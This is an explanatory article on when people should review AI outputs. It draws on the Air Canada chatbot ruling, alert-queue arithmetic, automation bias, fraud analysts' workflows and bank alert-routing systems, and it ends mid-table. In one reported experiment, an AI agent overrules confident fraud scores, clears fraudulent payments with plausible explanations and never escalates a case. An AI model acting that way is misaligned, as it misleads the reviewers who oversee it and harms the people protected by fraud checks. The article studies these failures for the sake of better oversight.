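# Human review of AI outputs: when a person should check, and what fraud detection and content moderation teach

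## What human review is and how a review queue is measured

Human review of AI outputs means sending some of what an automated system produces to a person, who can approve, change or stop it. Banks have long done this with payments that look like fraud, and social media companies with posts that may break their rules. Companies that run generative AI (models that write text or code) now do the same with answers, documents and the actions of agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as running commands or paying out refunds. People can read only a small part of what these systems produce, so somebody has to decide which part to review, in what order and when.

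### Where a person can stand

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and then could not get the difference back. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's technology, which may have been much simpler than a current model, but a person could have checked the output at the same points.

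An employee could have checked the answer before Moffatt saw it. This is called review before action, because a person must decide before the company releases the output or takes the action. It would have prevented the whole affair, but it would also have made every customer wait for an employee, which defeats much of the purpose of a chatbot. Review before action is more practical for paying the refund, since a customer can wait a day for money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds, cancelled orders and payments among the actions that a person should oversee until the company has more confidence in the agent.

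Or an employee could have read a sample of conversations afterwards, say one in a thousand. This is one form of review after action, in which a person checks a decision that has already taken effect. The sample would eventually have included the mistaken answer, and the company could have corrected it for later customers, but Moffatt would already have bought two expensive tickets.

A program could also have checked each answer against the fare rules and marked the ones that did not match. An alert is a case that an automated system has marked for a person to look at. The review queue consists of the cases waiting for a reviewer and the rule that orders them. Review happens before action if the program holds the answer until someone has looked at it, and after action if the answer goes out without waiting. Escalation means that a reviewer who cannot settle a case passes it to someone with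 more authority, time or expertise.

Moffatt's case got human review only in the last position, on appeal. After some weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted on 8 February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the company could update it. Air Canada still did not give the refund, and a year later the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Appeals miss the errors that customers don't notice or don't have the patience to pursue. If a chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that no discount exists, the passenger will probably pay full fare and never complain. Customers who do seek help can at least reach a person sooner than Moffatt did. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that a California rule taking effect on 1 January requires businesses to try to connect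 a chatbot customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back.

A customer can speak to an employee without anyone reviewing the AI output. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the first day, and an employee quoted the reduced fare, about $380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the fare later.

### Four reasons for wanting a person

Which of these positions is right depends on why a person is needed. If an error could be very harmful or impossible to undo, the person has to check before the action, because a later check would come too late to prevent the damage. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each of an agent's tools on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and pausing or escalating when the rating is high. But AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents, warns that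 sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, a failure that researchers have since measured among users of coding agents.

Sometimes the person has, or can get, information that the model lacks. An airline employee can call the passenger, or ask a colleague what the fare desk agreed. The person should step in where that information would change the decision, usually through deferral, in which the model passes the decision to the person instead of making it. But the reviewer must actually have the extra information. Someone who sees only a machine's reading of an invoice or bank statement has little to check it against. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, asks that the reviewer be able to see the original image beside the machine's reading, with the relevant region marked.

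A third reason is that someone must answer for the decision. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, even though nobody had reviewed the chatbot's mistake. An organisation may still want a named employee to answer for each serious decision. That employee must be able to change the decision before it takes effect or reverse it on appeal; otherwise they would be blamed for a decision they didn't control. AWS recommends keeping a log of who approved what and when.

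The system may also need labels. A label is the verdict that someone later attaches to a case (this refund promise was wrong, that one was fine), and the operator uses labels to measure and retrain the system. Review for this purpose works best after the action, on a random sample that includes cases nobody flagged. Reviewing those unflagged cases is called below-threshold testing, and nearly all of them will be good. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how American states might check food-assistance payments. In the simulation, some types of error are invisible to the AI even when it flags every error of the types it can detect, and ordinary review of the unflagged cases finds them.

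### Counting the alerts

Suppose a company's models produce 1,000,000 outputs and 1% of them (the base rate), or 10,000, are bad. A detector catches 60% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It raises 55,500 alerts, of which 6,000 are true (60% of 10,000) and 49,500 are false (5% of 990,000).

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector catches, here 60%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be bad cases, here 6,000 out of 55,500, or about 11%. The other 89% are false positives, good cases wrongly marked as bad. The detector wrongly flags only one good output in twenty, but there are 99 good outputs for every bad one, so false positives far outnumber the bad cases it catches. If 10% of outputs were bad, the same detector would have a precision of 57%. A company therefore can't learn much from another company's precision figure unless their base rates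 are similar.

Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a case goes to review. Moving the threshold improves one number and worsens the other. The middle row of this table is the example above; the other rows are invented but show a typical tradeoff.

| Threshold | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
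| Strict | 40% | 1% | 4,000 | 9,900 | 29% |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 6,000 | 49,500 | 11% |
| Loose | 80% | 15% | 8,000 | 148,500 | 5% |

Going from the middle threshold to the loose one catches 2,000 more bad outputs and adds 101,000 alerts. Only about 2% of these extra alerts are real, compared with 5% of all alerts at the loose threshold. The 2% figure is the relevant one for choosing between the thresholds, because the choice is whether to pay for reviewing the extra alerts. Capacity, the number of cases that the reviewers can decide properly in a given time, may settle the choice first, but limiting alerts to fit capacity is sometimes unlawful. Until about 2014 U.S. Bank capped its money-laundering alerts to fit the number of its investigators, and in 2018 US authorities penalised it for doing so.

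In practice, nobody knows the values in the table's recall column. Reviewers who see only alerts can measure precision, but they learn nothing about the bad outputs that weren't flagged. At the middle threshold, 944,500 outputs go unflagged and 4,000 of them are bad, about one in 236, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain about four bad ones. That is enough to show that the problem exists, but too few to measure it well. According to Lonkar, to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a thousand, reviewers must check about 2,995 independent cases and find no errors.

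### When a review is worth its cost

A case should go to a person when the loss that the reviewer can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review. Lonkar derives this condition for a single field in a document, and it carries over to any output. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong one goes through, *r* the chance that it is still wrong after review, and *c* the cost of reviewing. Accepting the output at once has an expected loss of *pL*. Reviewing it has an expected loss of *c* + *rL*. Review is better when

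(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *c*.

If the reviewer catches a share *e* of the errors and doesn't make any good outputs worse, then *r* is *p*(1 − *e*) and the condition becomes *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

In the refund example, suppose a wrong promise costs the company $100, a review costs $4 (including the cost of the customer's wait), and reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see. An average alert at the middle threshold has a *p* of 10.8%, so reviewing it prevents $9.73 of expected loss and is worth the $4. An unflagged output has a *p* of 0.42%, so reviewing it prevents only 38 cents. Reviewing the extra alerts from the loose threshold would prevent $1.78 each, so the company should keep the middle threshold. If a wrong promise cost $1,000, the extra alerts would be worth reviewing. This is why Lonkar rejects a single confidence threshold for fields whose errors have different consequences.

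*Counting the Bandages* (2026) does a similar calculation in time instead of money. A full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours, so checking everything saves time once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes out of 600). The reviewers in its experiment were AI models. They mostly checked either every line or none, and switched from one to the other near the break-even point.

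*c* is hard to estimate because an hour spent on one case delays all the others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this delay in its model of when to review. A reviewer should open a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κ*K*), where θ is the harm that review time does by delaying the rest of the queue, κ is how fast reviewing reduces the risk, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. When the queue grows, θ rises and more drafts go through unread. In one worked example, making risky drafts more common, with everything else unchanged, raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers responding sensibly to a long queue therefore skipped more of the doubtful drafts just when there were more of them.

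The rule also changes the order of the queue, because a reviewer can sometimes do more good by checking an output that is less likely to be wrong. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review only 144. One ranking used the risk of error alone. The other multiplied that risk by how readily someone could correct the error and by its impact. Both queues contained nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to repair about 102 in the second, compared with about 43 in the first. This was partly because the second ranking gave low priority to errors that are hard to fix. In one breakdown, no answers that overstated the scope of a finding were selected for review. Park and colleagues scored repairs by fixed rules, without human reviewers, so the gain in a real office could be smaller.

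### How many errors the reviewer catches

Everything above depends on *e*, the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Companies that count a human checkpoint as a safeguard often assume *e* is close to one. In the refund example, review breaks even when the reviewer catches 37% of the bad promises. A reviewer who catches a quarter of them prevents $2.70 of loss per alert at a cost of $4, so the company would do better to send nothing to review.

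Measured values vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The tool was simulated and was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't describe daily practice. By contrast, *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to catch than written mistakes, because the clinician has to notice that something is missing.

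The radiologists' result is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it. The bias produces errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Heavy workload, suggestions that are difficult to verify, and reliable systems all make it worse. People who have learned that a system is usually right stop looking for its mistakes. Explanations from the system do little to help and sometimes increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about designs that make reviewers do some independent checking.

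An operator can measure *e* using Lonkar's list of things to record, particularly how often reviewers accept a known machine error and how often they "correct" an output that was right. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure because a reviewer who cleared every alert in the middle queue above without reading it would be right 89% of the time.

In the largest recent synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, the studies vary widely, and working with an AI covers more than reviewing its outputs. Still, the figure agrees with the same researchers' 2024 analysis of mostly older systems. *Faster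 AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that analysis, the combination did better than the stronger party alone when that was the person (+0.46) and worse when it was the AI (−0.54). So where the model is already the better judge, routine human correction may well lower accuracy, and the case for a reviewer has to rest on accountability, on labels or on something the reviewer knows that the model does not.

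## Payment fraud: how an alert reaches an analyst

In card fraud, the reviewer can get information the model lacks by phoning the cardholder to ask whether they made the payment. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, described how a payment leads to that call, using a simplified version of the system their industrial partner ran daily. The system has five layers, and only the last consists of people.

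### From the terminal to the phone call

Suppose a thief has copied someone's card number and uses it to order a €300 phone from an online shop. The terminal first checks, within a few milliseconds, that the card is active, that the balance and spending limit cover the price, and that there haven't been too many attempts. (For a chip card in a shop, it would also check the PIN.) Blocking rules then refuse payments that are obviously fraudulent. The real rules are confidential, but a realistic one would refuse any internet payment on an unsecured website. These rules use only the payment request, not the customer's history. Nobody checks a refusal before it takes effect, so the rules have to be very precise or they will turn away many genuine customers.

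If the order passes both layers, the company authorises the payment, and any later check is review after action. The company now has time to compare the purchase with the customer's habits, such as their average spending, how often they have paid that day and where they last used the card. The third layer, the scoring rules, turns these comparisons into a score. One rule might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. The fourth layer is a model trained on past transactions, which estimates the probability of fraud and can detect combinations that no investigator has thought to write a rule for. These two layers raise alerts but cannot stop a payment, and only a limited number of alerts reach an investigator.

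The investigator sees the payment and its scores, phones the cardholder, and records the payment as genuine or fraudulent. If it was fraudulent, the investigator blocks the card at once and usually goes through its other recent payments. Blocking the card is too late to stop the €300 order, but it can prevent further fraudulent payments.

The system can refuse a single payment without human review, but after an alert, a person must decide whether to block the card. Investigators also write the blocking and scoring rules and remove those that raise too many false alerts, so their judgement affects millions of payments that none of them reviews. They can't edit the learned model directly and influence it only through their verdicts, which the company uses to retrain it.

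The sooner the phone call comes, the more fraud it can prevent. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the time between the first fraud on a card and when the company blocked the card. About 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and about 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. These delays include frauds that raised no alert and were discovered only when a customer complained, so they measure the whole system and not just the wait in the queue.

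Meanwhile, people go on using the card. More than 90% of the compromised cards had another payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. Some of these payments were also fraudulent, but later payments can help show whether an earlier one was fraud. For example, a payment from a foreign country looks less suspicious if several more from the same country follow, because the cardholder may be on holiday. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to use the payments after a suspicious one as well as those before it. On a dataset of more than 30 million transactions, it detected fraud better than a similar model that used only the earlier payments. A company could use such a model to re-rank the alerts that are still waiting, because payments made later in the day may clarify a doubtful case.

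### Quick labels and late labels

The phone calls also produce labels, which arrive within a day or so, but there are very few of these labels. In their experiments, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Their larger dataset contains about 185,000 transactions a day, of which roughly 440 are fraudulent.

The other labels come from customers, who read their statements and dispute payments they didn't make. Disputes can take a while to arrive because some customers rarely check and the paperwork takes time. If nobody has disputed a payment after perhaps a month, the company counts it as genuine. This eventually gives nearly every transaction a label, but by then the thieves may have changed their methods.

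Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argued against training one model on all the labels together, because the two sets represent different problems. Investigators' verdicts are recent and contain a lot of fraud, since they come from the cards that looked most suspicious. The late labels cover ordinary customers too, but they are old, and about 99.8% of them mark genuine transactions. The investigators' verdicts would also be far outnumbered. In the main experiments, the late labels covered eight days, or about 1.5 million transactions, while fifteen days of phone calls covered only 1,500 cards.

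They therefore trained one model on the investigators' verdicts and another on the late labels, and averaged the two probabilities:

*P*(fraud) = ½ × *P*(fraud, from quick labels) + ½ × *P*(fraud, from late labels).

The test used 21.8 million online card transactions from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15. Each day the model ranked the transactions, simulated investigators checked the 100 riskiest cards, and their verdicts went into the next day's training. The table gives the daily averages for five ways of training the model. The third row shows an ideal case in which investigators correctly label every transaction from the past week, which no company could achieve.

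| Labels used for training | Alerted transactions that were fraud, 2013–14 | Same, 2014–15 | Checked cards that were compromised, 2013–14 | Same, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and late, trained separately | 75% | 77% | 35% | 37% |
| Quick only | 73% | 73% | 32% | 32% |
| Every recent transaction (ideal) | 58% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
| Quick and late, pooled | 54% | 61% | 22% | 25% |
| Late only | 50% | 57% | 21% | 25% |

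In the later period, investigators making 100 phone calls a day found 37 compromised cards with separate training, the best method, instead of 25 without it. The other 63 calls reached customers whose cards were fine. The percentages are lower for cards than for transactions because several of the frauds flagged often involve the same card. The card figure matters more to investigators because they make one call per card.

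The model learned more from 1,500 checked cards than from a full set of correct labels because it only has to get the top of the list right. Nearly all transactions are plainly genuine, and learning to recognise them doesn't help it tell a stolen card from a customer who is behaving strangely. Over the whole list, the ideal model did better. In 2014–15 it ranked a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment 96% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on quick labels alone. A company that judged its models by this common measure would have chosen the less useful one for its investigators.

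The results varied a lot from day to day. Precision peaked in February 2015, when the data had the most compromised cards, and was low in October 2014, when it had the fewest. A manager who saw only the alert precision could have thought the model was failing when there were just fewer compromised cards to find.

### Learning mostly from suspects

The quick labels have a defect that researchers call selective labels, because whether a case gets a label depends on the system's earlier decision. Investigators phone the customers whose payments the model scores as suspicious, and their answers train the model further on payments of that kind. If thieves find a method that the model scores as safe, investigators don't look at those payments, so no quick label corrects the model.

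The standard statistical remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of case that rarely enter the sample. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the model trained on quick labels, the precision of its alerts fell from 73% to 68% in the later dataset and from 73% to 59% in the earlier one. The payments that look most like fraud are the most likely to enter the sample, so the correction reduced the influence of the examples the model needed most.

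Customers' complaints are a better remedy, because a cardholder can dispute a payment that the model rated as safe. Many other uses of review lack this check. But if a customer overlooks a small theft, the company eventually labels the payment as genuine and trains the model to let similar payments through. Complaints can also miss wrongly refused payments, because the customer has no charge to dispute and may just use another card.

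The remaining option is to check some payments at random, a form of below-threshold testing. The sources disagree about whether companies do this. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues wrote that investigators would ignore requests to check payments merely because the answers would be informative. Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) write in *FIA Framework* that real alert systems routinely send a random selection for manual review. Practice may differ between companies. Investigators would have reason to resist, because at a fraud rate of 0.24%, ten random checks a day would find one fraud about every six weeks. If those checks replaced the bottom ten on the daily list of 100 cards, investigators would probably miss up to four compromised cards a day. A company that wants random checks should therefore set aside time for them, so that investigators don't have to choose between checking a random payment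 and checking a suspicious card.

### What analysts do with a score

Analysts do review some payments before an online shop accepts or rejects the order, because the shop can hold the order for a while. Two experiments studied analysts who decide whether to accept orders for a large online merchant. The merchant's model scores every order from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of orders) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts decide most of the cases in between, where the model is least certain.

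In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied what these analysts should see on their screens. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 real transactions from the uncertain band. For the first 200, they saw only the order details and the customer's history. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the other 900, they also saw an explanation of the score, which listed the six facts that raised or lowered it most. Three common methods (LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter) each generated 300 of these explanations.

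The score cut the analysts' average time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Half of the transactions in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been about as accurate. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, although none of the differences from the score alone was statistically significant. The fall in accuracy was itself uncertain (*p* = 0.08, significant only because the researchers had set the threshold at 0.10). If the results are right, they suggest hiding the score from the analysts.

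Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with a more realistic design in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). They gave the same three analysts transactions they hadn't seen before, 500 for each of seven versions of the screen. This time 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real queue, and the analysts could escalate a case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two of the versions were placebos, with explanations made of randomly chosen facts or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

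| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Time, first study | Accuracy, second study | Time, second study | Fraud caught, second study | Revenue lost, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s | 38–41% | 9.7–11.6% |
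| Details, score and placebo | not tested | not tested | 81–83% | 56–62 s | 30–39% | 9.0–9.7% |

The score again saved time, but this time accuracy rose instead of falling. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix of cases had distorted the first result. Analysts who are used to seeing mostly genuine orders will approve too many when half are fraudulent, so the first result is weak evidence of how they use a score at work.

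Accuracy is a poor measure here too, since approving every order would have scored 85%, more than the professionals scored with any version of the screen. The second study therefore measured financial loss, assuming that an approved fraud costs the merchant three times the order's value, including penalties and the further fraud that lax checking attracts. It put the cost of rejecting a genuine order at 0.8 times its value, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. The last column of the table shows the loss from wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. The score reduced this loss only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It helped the analysts reject fewer genuine orders but not catch more fraud.

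Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and placebo explanations did about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts felt more confident with real explanations, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, 24% with the score alone and 12% with neither. Asking them whether the explanations helped would therefore have given a misleading answer.

Both experiments had only three analysts from one merchant, who started without the score and received it later, so some of the improvement in speed may come from practice with the task. The second is still the better guide to the merchant's real queue, and its finding on speed agrees with the first.

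The study's most useful finding may be that professional analysts caught only about half of the frauds in the queue, with or without the score. That puts *e* at about 0.5 for these difficult cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the model and the analysts were picking up the same signals from the same data. If so, the analyst adds little by reading the order again. New information comes mainly from escalation, when the senior analyst does further research or contacts the customer.

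The analysts escalated 5.9% of cases for a second look without the score and 2.2% with it. The study counted each escalation as ten extra minutes of work, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per case. The analysts' own reading got only slightly faster. The drop in escalations didn't cost the merchant money in the experiment, but a company that introduces scores should watch its escalation rate, since faster reviews may just reflect fewer escalations.

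### Language models as investigators

Since 2025, researchers and banks have been using language models for the work between the alert and the decision: looking up past payments, comparing them and writing the case file. Shuster and colleagues built a system, called the FAA framework in an earlier version, that divides this work among several agents. The first plans the next step of the investigation. If the suspicious payment took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home, that step might be to find out where the card has been used in the past week. A second agent writes and runs code to get the answer from the transaction database and draw a map, and a third interprets the map. The first agent then decides whether to continue. After about seven steps on average, another agent writes a report for the analyst, and one more reads the report and gives a verdict.

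On 500 simulated transactions, half of them fraudulent, the system's verdicts were nearly always right. In one of the two datasets, it caught 246 of 250 frauds and wrongly returned a fraud verdict for 6 of 250 genuine customers. As with the first experiment on analysts, the even split makes fraud verdicts look more reliable than they would be where fraud is rarer. With the same error rates, 88% of them would be correct in the merchant's queue, where 15% of orders are fraudulent. If the system investigated every card payment, at a fraud rate of 0.24%, only about 9% would be correct.

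A second test was closer to real use. A conventional model scored about half a million simulated transactions, and the agents investigated only the 1,500 it was least certain about. This raised the share of fraud caught from 68.0% to 74.3% in one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% in the other, and removed some false alarms. That is a good result from investigating 0.3% of the transactions. But no human analyst took part, because the researchers had no fraud expert available. Other language models graded the quality of the evidence instead, and the study doesn't show whether an analyst with the report would decide better or faster than one without it.

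It also doesn't give the cost of an investigation, in which the agents read more than 200,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) per case. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 works on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None clearly reported how much time or money each decision takes, and none tested whether the model's stated probabilities could be trusted. Without those numbers, a bank can't work out which alerts are worth having an agent investigate.

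A smaller experiment had a less encouraging result. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave an agent 60 difficult simulated cases along with a conventional model's score for each. The agent got 39 right, while calling every case with a score of at least 0.5 a fraud got 43 right. The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, which is far weaker than current models, and a gap of four cases could be chance. But all eight times the agent overruled the score, it cleared a payment scored as fraud, and six of those payments were fraudulent. One was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" but cleared the payment because it resembled a legitimate one in the reference data.

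Each of these wrong verdicts came with a plausible explanation, so an analyst who reviewed cases by reading the agent's reasons would have had trouble spotting them. The agent could have passed cases to a person, but it didn't do so in any of the 60. Sharma therefore tried a fixed rule that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts a confident score. The rule caught two of the agent's 21 errors. Disagreement is a useful reason to escalate, but it can't reveal cases that the model and the agent both get wrong.

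Banks already use such tools. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time needed to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money, and writes a short account of each alert for a team of three analysts. In its first month of live use, the system raised 302 alerts, compared with 211 a month from the older rule-based system. Its developers attribute the increase to broader coverage rather than noise. The analysts said the written accounts made the alerts easier to judge, but the merchant's analysts also felt more confident with explanations that didn't improve their decisions.

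In these systems the analyst still decides whether the alert is real and what to do about it, even when the result is a formal report to the authorities. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) presents agents that draft suspicious activity reports, which American banks use to report possible money laundering. Human investigators then correct and complete the drafts.

Other designs also take the decision away from the analyst. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that examines business accounts criminals may have taken over. The agent spends about three minutes on an account, and an automatic stage then decides whether to act. A person reviews the decision only for some managed accounts, where wrongly shutting out a real business would do the most damage. Otherwise, experts label cases so that the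 company can train the system and measure its errors.

If an agent closes alerts by itself, people should check the ones it closes. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models on alerts that a bank gets when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. The models sent much less work to the second level of review, but they also cleared about 2% of the listed people whom a simple rule would have escalated. The paper, whose author works for a bank, concludes that the cleared alerts need human review and the escalated ones do not. Many banks would be tempted to do the opposite, because escalated cases reach an analyst anyway and cleared ones leave the queue.

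Clearing alerts automatically also worsens the selective labels problem. When an agent closes a card alert, nobody phones the customer, so the company loses the quick label the call would have produced. A defrauded customer may still complain a few weeks later, but a sanctioned person whose alert was wrongly cleared has no reason to, so the bank will learn of the mistake only if someone rechecks the alert.

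## Bank account fraud: dividing alerts between a model and a team of analysts

The online merchant's model decides the orders it can classify with high confidence and leaves most of the others to analysts. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow showed that a machine that sorts things into classes should decline to answer when its most likely answer isn't likely enough, and that the threshold depends on the cost of declining compared with the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs €100 and having a person decide costs €10, the machine should pass the case to a person whenever its best answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

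Madras, Pitassi and Zemel objected in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) that Chow's rule sets a penalty for asking a person but ignores how likely that person is to be right. If a model is unsure about an application because the form contains too little information, an analyst who reads the same form may be just as unsure. Their alternative, learning to defer, also estimates the person's chance of being right and gives the case to whichever of the two has the better chance. Suppose the model is 60% sure of one case and 85% sure of another, while an analyst would be right 55% of the time on the first and 95% on the second. If the analyst has time for only one case, Chow's rule sends the first and learning to defer sends the second.

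### How DeCCaF assigns each alert

Early methods for learning to defer didn't suit a bank. Most needed every analyst to judge every training case, while a bank normally has one analyst look at each alert. They also set no limit on anyone's workload, so an analyst who was better than all the others would have received every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system designed to remove both problems. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

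The example is applications to open a bank account. An alert model screens every application and flags some of them, and the bank automatically accepts the rest. DeCCaF assigns each flagged application to an analyst or a model. This is review before action, because the bank opens a flagged applicant's account only after the analyst or model accepts the application.

DeCCaF starts with a fraud model, trained on past alerts, that estimates the probability that each flagged application is fraudulent. This estimate also gives the chance that the model's own decision is right. For example, if the model estimates a 30% probability of fraud and rejects the application, it has a 30% chance of being right.

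A second model estimates the same chance for each analyst. It uses the application's details and the analyst's identity, and it learns from past alerts for which the bank knows both the analyst's verdict and whether the application was fraudulent. Because one model covers the whole team, it can learn from everyone's record which kinds of application most analysts find hard, and still adjust for an individual analyst where there is enough data.

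A solver then looks at all the day's alerts together. It chooses the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions, without giving any analyst more alerts than they can handle. In symbols, let *P*ᵢⱼ be the estimated probability that decision-maker *j* (an analyst or the fraud model) gets alert *i* right. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if alert *i* goes to *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *H*ⱼ be the capacity of analyst *j* that day. The solver chooses the values of *A* that

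maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ*A*ᵢⱼ,

subject to Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every alert and Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ ≤ *H*ⱼ for every analyst.

The published paper has "arg min" in front of this sum, a misprint that would send each alert to whoever was most likely to get it wrong. The paper's text describes maximizing the sum, and Pearson (2024) writes the same objective with "argmax" in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*.

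The bank supplies the capacities each day, so if an analyst is ill, it sets that person's *H* to zero and doesn't have to retrain anything. The fraud model then has to handle some of the alerts that analysts would have reviewed. Some earlier methods trained the model mainly on the cases it would keep, ignoring its mistakes on those it would pass to people, so it would do worst on the alerts it took over during absences. Alves and colleagues therefore trained theirs on all the alerts.

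### What a mistake costs

Counting correct decisions isn't enough, because missing a fraud usually costs the bank more than turning away an honest customer. Let λ be the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the cost of a missed fraud. If the probability of fraud is *p*, rejecting the application has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)λ and accepting it has an expected cost of *p*. Rejecting is therefore better once

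*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

The main tests set λ at 0.057, so the bank should reject an applicant when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.057/1.057, or about 5.4%. It should therefore reject even an applicant who is 94% likely to be honest.

That is hard on the applicant, who may lose access to an account or to credit. Alves and colleagues derived the ratio from a target, not from any bank's financial records. The target was to catch as much fraud as possible while flagging 5% of honest applications. The alert model met it at a threshold of about 5.1%, and they worked backwards to the ratio that would make that threshold the right one. (A threshold of 5.1% gives a ratio of 0.054, slightly less than the one in the paper.) A different model would have produced a different ratio for the same bank, so they also tested a ratio five times smaller, which puts the right threshold at 1.1%, and one five times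 larger, which puts it at 22%.

DeCCaF includes these costs when it trains its two models, by giving each honest application only λ times the weight of a fraudulent one. Working through an example by hand is easier with the expected costs themselves.

Suppose missing a fraud costs €1,000 and rejecting an honest applicant costs €57. Alerts arrive for three applications, A, B and C. Two analysts, Ines and Rui, have time to review one each, so the fraud model must decide the third. The model gives A a 30% chance of being fraudulent and would reject it, at an expected cost of 70% × €57, or €40. It gives B a 6% chance and would reject it too, at an expected cost of €54. It gives C a 3% chance and would accept it, at an expected cost of 3% × €1,000, or €30. If Ines reviews A, she has a 14% chance of rejecting an honest applicant and a 0.4% chance of missing a fraud, so her expected cost is €8 +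 €4 = €12. The analysts' other expected costs are calculated the same way.

| Application | Fraud model decides | Ines decides | Rui decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €40 | €12 | €18 |
| B | €54 | €52 | €50 |
| C | €30 | €6 | €28 |

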